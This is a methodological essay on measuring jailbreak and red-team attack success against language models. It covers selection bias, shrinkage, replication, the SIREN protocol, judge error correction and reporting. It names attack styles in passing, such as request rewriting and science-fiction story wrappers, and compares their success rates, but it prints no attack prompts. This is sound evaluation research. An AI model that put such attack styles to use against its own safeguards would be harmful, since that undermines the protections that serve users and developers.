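Near-duplicate attacks cause the same problem as genetic variants that people inherit together. Suppose 150 of the 200 attacks are rewordings of one strong attack that works 60% of the time, while the other 50 are unrelated and work 20% of the time. The average is 50%, so if an unrelated attack scores 2 out of 10, shrinkage raises its estimate to about 33%. The 150 rewordings also provide much less independent evidence than 150 unrelated attacks would. Palmer and Pe'er dealt with linked variants by keeping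 only one from each region of the genome, chosen at random because choosing the strongest would have added another round of selection. A red team can likewise keep one randomly chosen attack from each family when it estimates the prior.

Finally, shrinkage can hide an exceptional attack. Suppose ordinary attacks average 5% and follow a beta distribution with *a* = 1 and *b* = 19. Under this prior, a 90% success rate is practically impossible. If a new kind of attack works 90% of the time and succeeds in 9 of its first 10 runs, the formula gives only 33%. Even after 90 successes in 100 runs, it gives 76%. Zhao, Lee and Barnes (2010), in *On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, stress that the method assumes exchangeable groups, meaning that nothing known beforehand sets one apart from the others. They warn of erratic and even misleading results when the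 groups differ significantly. An attack that works by a new mechanism may not belong in the same group as the rest, and a dangerous one is worth running again whatever its shrunken estimate.

### Replicating a chosen attack

In a held-out replication, the team chooses an attack, fixes its wording, settings and number of attempts, and then measures its success rate on data that played no part in the choice. Rerunning the attack on the same requests removes the luck in the model's responses, but the attack may also have been chosen because it happened to suit those requests. Testing it on new requests from the same source is the equivalent of geneticists replicating a finding in new people.

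Replication often takes few runs compared with the search. Trying 200 attacks ten times each takes 2,000 runs. If the winning attack has a true success rate of 20%, another 100 runs on 100 new requests would measure that rate to within about 8 percentage points at 95% confidence, and would add only 5% to the number of runs. With 400 runs, the margin would be about 4 points.

A team may prefer to replicate its ten best attacks in case the top scorer was mostly lucky. It should then report all ten results, because reporting only the best would bring back the winner's curse on a smaller scale.

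The team also needs to decide in advance what counts as a successful replication. Palmer and Pe'er found several definitions in use in genetics, which made papers hard to compare. Requiring an attack to match its original success rate is too strict. The attack that scored 63% with a true rate of 37% would succeed about 11 times in 30 new runs, and a team expecting 19 might conclude that it had stopped working, even though it was still nearly twice as effective as the average attack. A better test compares the new result with a fresh baseline and reports the size of the difference.

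Replication removes the bias on average but doesn't make a small study precise. When Hu and Tang measured the total gain from a prompt search on 64 items that the search had never used, the average bias disappeared, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### SIREN, a protocol for searches over prompts

An automated search can produce a different winning prompt each time, so a team may want to know how well the whole process works rather than how strong one winner is. Zhang and colleagues developed a protocol called SIREN for evaluating the result of such a search, but it estimates only how a fixed shortlist performs on new data under a fixed rule for choosing from it.

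It works as follows:

1. Finish the search and freeze a shortlist of candidates, such as the best ten.
2. Take a pool of test items that the search didn't use, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on one half and use the scores to give each candidate a weight.
4. Measure the candidates on the other half and take the weighted average of their results.
5. Repeat with new splits, ten times in the main experiments, and average the results.
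6. Calculate a confidence interval by randomly reweighting the test items, without running the search again.

The weights come from a softmax rule, which gives a candidate with score *s* a weight proportional to exp(*s*/τ), where τ controls how strongly the rule favors high scores. The statistical theory requires a smooth rule because taking the top scorer can make the result jump when two candidates are nearly tied. In one simulation, intervals that should have contained the right answer 95% of the time did so 89.8% of the time with top-scorer selection and at least 93.7% with softmax.

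The choice of τ makes a large difference in red teaming. Zhang and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments, where scores lie between 0 and 1, so the weights are almost equal. Suppose a shortlist has one attack that works 60% of the time and nine that work 20% of the time, and the scores match these rates exactly. With τ = 1, the best attack gets a weight of 14%, and SIREN's estimate is about 26%. With τ = 0.1, that weight rises to 86%, and the estimate to about 54%. A team interested in its strongest attack would therefore need a small τ, or would do better to replicate that attack directly.

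Zhang and colleagues compared SIREN with the winner's raw score in 176 combinations of model, subject, search method and budget, using university-level questions in mathematics and law. When they judged both methods against the softmax rule's performance, SIREN's average error was 0.24 points and the raw score's was 1.85. When they judged each method against its own target, the errors were 0.24 and 0.22 points, so most of SIREN's apparent advantage in these tests came from estimating a different quantity. The raw score did much worse in a simulation with 50 equally good candidates, where it was 4.29 points too high and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 49.3% of the time.

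SIREN also takes the completed search as given, so it doesn't show how much the shortlist would vary if the team ran the search again. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. They tested SIREN on exam questions and programming tasks rather than on attacks. A red team that wants to evaluate its whole search process would need to repeat the search several times and test each winner on new requests.

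### Choosing between replication and shrinkage

| | Held-out replication | Shrinkage |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost | New runs for each chosen attack | None, if the logs are complete and contain several runs per attack |
| Main assumption | The target, settings, judge and source of requests stay the same | The prior fits the attacks under study |
| Best use | Estimating the success rate of one particular attack | Estimating the average of many chosen attacks, and deciding which to test next |
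| Main weakness | Imprecise with few runs | Wrong in a way that the selected results may not reveal |

Replication and shrinkage work well together. A team can shrink its search results to get realistic estimates, use those to decide how large the replication should be, and base its main claim on the new runs. If it can't run the attack again, for instance because the developer has withdrawn the model, reporting the shrunken estimate is usually better than reporting the raw score, provided the full search log exists.

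The best estimate also depends on the decision it will inform. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) compares corrections for experiments in which a company tests several options and adopts the best. No method was best for every purpose. Cross-fitting had the least bias when the options were similar, while the uncorrected score did best when they were very different. Corrections can also make an estimate more variable, sometimes so much that it's no longer clear whether the winner beats the existing option.

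Berman and colleagues distinguish the winner's true performance from that of the best available option. Suppose two attacks have true success rates of 30% and 20%, but the weaker one wins with a score of 35%. That score overstates the winner's success rate by 15 percentage points, but the strongest attack's by only 5. A developer who wants to know how vulnerable the model is cares more about the strongest attack, so correcting the winner's score to 20% would make the model look safer than it is. Replicating several of the top attacks reduces this risk.

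Combining an attack's original runs with its replication runs gives a larger sample but brings back part of the bias. Palmer and Pe'er report that many genetic studies combine their data this way because it makes real effects easier to detect. Suppose the best of 200 attacks scores 59% in its first ten runs, although its true rate is 20%, and then scores 20% in the replication. The combined rate is 39.5% with ten new runs and 23.5% with 100. The remaining bias is the original bias multiplied by the share of runs that came from the search.

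Shrinkage can use both sets of runs without this problem if the prior is correct, because it already allows for the luck in the first set. For the attack with a true rate of 37%, 6.3 successes in ten runs followed by 37 in 100 gives an estimate of (3 + 43.3)/(15 + 110), which is again 37%. If the prior is doubtful, using the replication result alone is safer, and it loses little precision when the search contributed only 10 of the 110 runs.

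## How to run and report a selected-prompt study

Official guidance on testing AI models doesn't yet cover studies of this kind. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from nine countries and the European Union, explicitly leaves out red teaming. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announces draft US guidance that is limited to automated benchmarks. The procedure below is therefore a proposal, not an established standard:

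1. State the estimand: the target, the population of prompts, the number of attempts and what counts as a success.
2. Log every prompt tried and the result of every run, including abandoned ones.
3. Write down the selection rule before seeing any results.
4. Do the selection run and apply the rule.
5. Freeze the selected prompts, the intervention and all settings.
6. Run the fresh baseline and the intervention side by side on the frozen set, in shuffled order, with the same number of attempts.
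7. Have people or a second judge check a random sample of responses from each condition.
8. Report the results for every frozen prompt.

Published recommendations support most of this. Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to define what they are measuring and to report the judge's error rates separately for each target and attack. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science tells evaluators to document every change they make to a test and to check automated scores against human judgments. Kaur recommends registering the sampling plan and decision criteria in advance. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* recommends reporting the selection rules and testing unmodified requests with the same settings and number of responses as the attack. The requirement to rerun prompts after selecting them comes from clinical trials.

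### Choosing the estimand

Real attackers retry, so a team may reasonably prefer to measure success within *K* attempts, but the fresh baseline then needs *K* attempts too. In the earlier example of 1,000 prompts, resubmitting each refused prompt unchanged ten times would succeed at least once for 57% of them. Suppose an attack cuts every prompt's chance of failing by 16%, which raises the one-shot rate from 16.7% to 30%. Within ten attempts, it would succeed on 92% of the refused prompts. The attack adds 35 points, but comparing it with the selection run would give a gain of 92 points.

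The number of attempts can also change which attack looks better. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* compared an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request with one that wraps it in a science-fiction story. Against the open model Vicuna, rewriting had a success rate of 64% and the story attack 32% when rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and the story attack only one. When both could generate at most five, the story attack succeeded 66% of the time and rewriting 16%. The lower limit also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. The paper recommends plotting success against the number of attempts, so that readers can choose the point that matches the attacker they have in mind.

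A team may also object that hard prompts are the population it wants to study. In that case, it does need a result on selected prompts, though several refusals define "hard" better than one does. The team still needs a fresh baseline whichever selection rule it uses.

There is also a good statistical reason to select prompts. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether making a model cheaper to run has also made it less accurate. It shows that questions on which both versions get the same result add computation but no evidence about which version is better. The paper recommends removing questions whose results are unlikely to change, and its method cut one benchmark almost in half while keeping most of the questions whose results did change.

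Removing prompts whose results don't change makes the measured difference larger. If results change on 10% of prompts and the overall success rate falls by 1 point, the success rate on those prompts falls by 10 points. Both numbers are correct, but they describe different sets of prompts, so the team must state which one it is reporting. The team must also use separate runs to predict which prompts will change, or it will be selecting on luck again.

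### Keeping records and protecting the prompts

A complete log lets other researchers calculate a different estimand from the same data. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments because the logs from earlier studies weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. Researchers can also use the log to calculate the overall success rate and the repeat correlation, which they need to estimate the artifact.

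Beyer and colleagues found that many papers test only 40 to 159 prompts from larger sets and describe the selection poorly or not at all. Using a subset saves the original researchers money, but anyone who wants a fair comparison must rerun older attacks on the new subset. Documenting the selection rule takes almost no effort. If the rule changes partway through, the team should record when and why, and treat all earlier runs as part of the selection.

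If researchers publish the prompts, developers may train on them. Kaur suggests that independent bodies hold test sets under controlled access. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a precedent, a US government program that keeps its test data hidden from the models it tests.

Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check whether the prompts are harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that one public set listed as prohibited political activity, and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. A reasonable compromise is to publish the selection rule, all the counts and a small random sample of the prompts, and to let an independent evaluator see the rest. The team can also publish a hash of the frozen set, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if anyone edited it.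 For the next study, the team can draw new prompts from the same source.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Fresh runs cost money, so the team has to choose between screening more prompts and running each one more often. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that helps with this choice. If a team runs each of *n* prompts *K* times under each of two conditions, the standard error of the difference between them is

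√[ (ω² + σ_A²/*K* + σ_B²/*K*) / *n* ],

where ω² is the variance of the true effect from prompt to prompt, and σ_A² and σ_B² are the average variances from luck in a single run under each condition. More runs per prompt reduce only the luck, while more prompts reduce everything.

Suppose a team can do 6,000 runs and draws prompts from the same population as in the example. Three-quarters of the prompts fail the selection run, so each kept prompt takes 1.33 runs to find and 2*K* runs to test. The table covers two attacks that each raise the success rate from 16.7% to 30%. The even attack cuts every prompt's chance of failing by 16%. The uneven attack cuts it by 64% for a random quarter of the prompts and does nothing for the rest.

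| Runs per condition | Prompts screened | Prompts kept | 95% interval, even attack | 95% interval, uneven attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,400 | 1,800 | ± 2.5 points | ± 2.5 points |
| 2 | 1,500 | 1,125 | ± 2.2 | ± 2.4 |
| 3 | 1,091 | 818 | ± 2.1 | ± 2.5 |
| 5 | 706 | 529 | ± 2.1 | ± 2.7 |
| 10 | 375 | 281 | ± 2.0 | ± 3.3 |

Two or three runs per condition work well for both kinds of attack. Ten runs do slightly better if the attack affects all prompts alike, but considerably worse if it works on only some of them. A team rarely knows in advance which kind of attack it has, so two is a sensible default.

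Evidence from ordinary benchmarks looks more like the even case. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that luck in individual answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions. Repeating questions is therefore worthwhile when new ones are scarce. In an example from Miller, running each of 198 questions ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference a test can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5. Running 1,980 different questions once each would take the same number of runs and lower it to 4.2 points.

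Stricter screening takes many runs. A team that keeps only prompts that fail five times in a row needs about 7.6 runs per kept prompt, even if it drops each prompt at its first success. The fresh baseline already removes the artifact, so the extra screening is worthwhile only if the team wants to study prompts that almost never work.

A team that can't repeat every prompt can repeat a random sample of them. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, using 880 programming tasks and 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and a random 220 of them twice, then used the disagreements between repeated runs to calculate the confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower on average than those from assigning the same number of runs to tasks at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. The method works best when repeated runs seldom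 disagree, so it should help more with plain requests than with attacks. The intervals apply only to the 880 tasks tested.

Even a very small study can include a fresh baseline. With 333 runs, a team could screen 133 prompts, keep 100 and run each once with the attack and once without. The margin of error would be about 11 points, which is precise enough to confirm a 50-point gain but not to measure a 13-point one. This supports an argument Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, that small datasets can be adequate when the effect is large.

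### Checking the judge

Beyer and colleagues recommend checking about 100 responses by hand for each new attack or defence. The report should then give the judge's false-positive rate as well as its overall agreement with people. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes this rate among its measures because false positives inflate the attack success rate.

A judge's rate of agreement with people can hide how many of its reported successes are false. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, checked two judges on samples in which the judge had labeled half of the attacks successful. People agreed with one judge on 94% of the attacks and with the other on 98%. Every disagreement was a false success, so 12% of the first judge's successes and 4% of the second's were wrong.

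Once the team knows the error rates, it can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the formula

true success rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*t* − *f*),

where *r* is the rate the judge reports, *t* is the share of real successes it catches and *f* is the share of harmless responses it wrongly flags. Their confidence interval includes the uncertainty in *t* and *f*, which come from a limited number of human labels.

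Suppose the team uses its 6,000 runs to test the even attack with two runs per condition. The judge reports success rates of 16.7% for the fresh baseline and 30% for the attack. People then label 420 responses from each condition, taking no more than one per prompt:

| | Real successes | Caught by the judge | Harmless responses | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh baseline | 70 | 63 (90%) | 350 | 7 (2%) |
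| With the attack | 120 | 108 (90%) | 300 | 18 (6%) |

The corrected baseline is still 16.7%, because the missed successes and false flags happen to cancel out. The corrected rate for the attack is 28.6%, which reduces the effect from 13.3 points to 11.9. The margin of error grows from 2.2 points to 4.4, mostly because of uncertainty about the judge. Doubling the number of labels would reduce it to 3.6 points, while doubling the number of prompts would reduce it only to 4.0.

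The two conditions need separate error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against assuming that one set of error rates fits every model, and the same applies to attacks. If the team had pooled its labels, it would have used a false-positive rate of 3.8% for both conditions, and the correction would have moved the estimated effect in the wrong direction, to 15.5 points.

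### The numbers to report

The next table gives the minimum set of numbers, filled in for this invented study.

| What to report | Invented study |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Share of single attempts that succeed, on requests this model has refused once |
| Prompts screened and kept | 1,500 screened, 1,125 kept |
| Selection rule | Keep every prompt that fails in one run |
| Runs per prompt | 1 selection run, 2 fresh baseline runs, 2 runs with the attack |
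| Success rate in the selection run | 25% of all prompts, 0% of kept prompts |
| Fresh-baseline rate | 16.7% (375 of 2,250 runs) |
| Rate with the attack | 30.0% (675 of 2,250 runs) |
| Difference, with 95% interval clustered by prompt | 13.3 points (11.1 to 15.6) |
| Real successes the judge missed | 10% in both conditions |
| Harmless responses the judge flagged | 2% in the baseline, 6% with the attack |
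| Difference after correcting for judge errors | 11.9 points (7.5 to 16.3) |

The usual headline from the same data would be that the attack raises the success rate from 0% to 30% on 1,125 requests that the model refuses. The corrected one-shot effect is 11.9 points, about two-fifths of that increase. If the team counted a request as broken when either of two attempts succeeded, the headline would be 0% to 49%, but 27% of the requests would have succeeded at least once in two attempts without the attack.

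Clustering by prompt means treating each prompt, rather than each run, as one observation. The team averages each prompt's results in each condition, subtracts the baseline average from the attack average, and calculates the standard error from those 1,125 differences. Counting all the runs as independent would make the interval for the baseline rate too narrow, at ±1.5 points instead of ±1.7. This understatement grows with the number of runs per prompt and with how much success rates vary between prompts.

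Prompts built from the same template should form one cluster. Kaur calculates that if each template produces 25 prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.1, the set carries about 29% as much information as the same number of independent prompts. Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one in real data from a reading test with many questions about each passage. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40% to 60% too small.

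That paper also uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. A red team can run this test on the two fresh baseline runs it already has. The difference between them should be close to zero.

### What a clean test or a single failure shows

Kaur works out what a team can conclude from finding zero or one success in a test of 520 prompts, the size of a widely used set called AdvBench. If none of the 520 responses is harmful, the true rate is below 0.57%, or about one in 174, with 95% confidence. The test could still miss a rarer problem, since a model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would pass the whole test 59.4% of the time.

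The value of either result depends on which harm rates the team is trying to distinguish. The table shows how strongly each result favors a given rate over half that rate.

| Rates compared | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | Favors 0.5% by a factor of 13.7 | Favors 0.5% by a factor of 6.8 |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | Favors 0.05% by a factor of 1.3 | Favors 0.1% by a factor of 1.5 |

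Kaur measures evidence by the logarithm of these factors. In the first row, the clean test is then 1.4 times as strong as the single failure, and in the second, the single failure is 1.7 times as strong as the clean test. But both results in the first row favor the safer model, because a 1% harm rate should produce about five failures. The first comparison therefore doesn't mean that a clean test could outweigh a failure found elsewhere.

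A single reproduced failure is still useful without an estimated rate because it shows that the failure can happen. The team should report it separately, with the number of attempts to reproduce it and the number that succeeded.

Kaur's figures for a clean test assume that nobody chose the prompts by their results on the same model. If a team collects 520 prompts the model refused, the selection run is bound to be clean and provides no evidence of safety. A second run that is also clean does provide evidence, but the 0.57% limit applies to prompts the model has already refused once, which are safer than average.

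The trials counted must also be independent. Kaur points out that an expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the response to the last, has carried out only one trial. Repeating the trial means starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared information.

### Estimating the artifact in a published study

Many published studies have no fresh baseline, but a reader can still estimate a range for the artifact if the paper gives the overall success rate μ in the selection run. For prompts that failed once, the missing baseline is μ(1 − ρ), where ρ is the repeat correlation, so the reader needs only a plausible range for ρ.

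Suppose a paper sends 400 requests and the model complies with 80, so μ is 20%. The researchers then add an attack to the 320 refused requests, and 12% succeed. Larsen's data on plain requests repeated word for word suggested a ρ of 0.80 to 0.86. Many attacks reword the request, which can lower ρ considerably, so a cautious reader might allow for a ρ from 0.3 to 0.85. The missing baseline is then between 3% and 14%, and the attack's true effect is between −2 and +9 points, so the paper hasn't shown that the attack works. If 60% had succeeded, the true effect would be between 46 and 57 points, and the lack of a fresh baseline would matter much less.

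When a defence is tested on prompts that succeeded once, the expected success rate without the defence is μ + ρ(1 − μ). Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of requests, and a defence appears to cut the rate on those successful requests from 100% to 10%. The values of ρ calculated from Feng and colleagues' data on attacks ranged from 0.06 to 0.63, so the rate without the defence would have been between 25% and 70%. The true reduction is therefore between 15 and 60 points, not 90. Because this range is so wide, the study needs a fresh baseline.

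If the researchers required several refusals, the artifact is smaller. With five refusals in a row, the missing baseline in the first example would be between about 0.7% and 6.4%. This range uses the earlier formula for the reliability of repeated measurements and assumes beta-distributed success probabilities. If the paper gives no information about ρ and the reader has no comparable data, the reader can set ρ to zero to get the worst case. For prompts that failed, the artifact can't be larger than μ, as long as the attack gets one attempt per prompt and nothing else has changed.

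If the attack gets *K* attempts per prompt, the limit is *K* times as high. With an overall success rate of 1% and ten attempts, retrying alone could add at most 10 percentage points. With 100 attempts, the limit is 100 points, which no result can exceed, so only a baseline with the same number of attempts can show whether the attack helped.

When a paper doesn't report the selection run, a reader can instead use the success rate for unmodified requests on the full test set, provided it comes from the same target, settings and judge. These calculations don't account for judge errors or changes to the target between runs, either of which could put the true effect outside the range.
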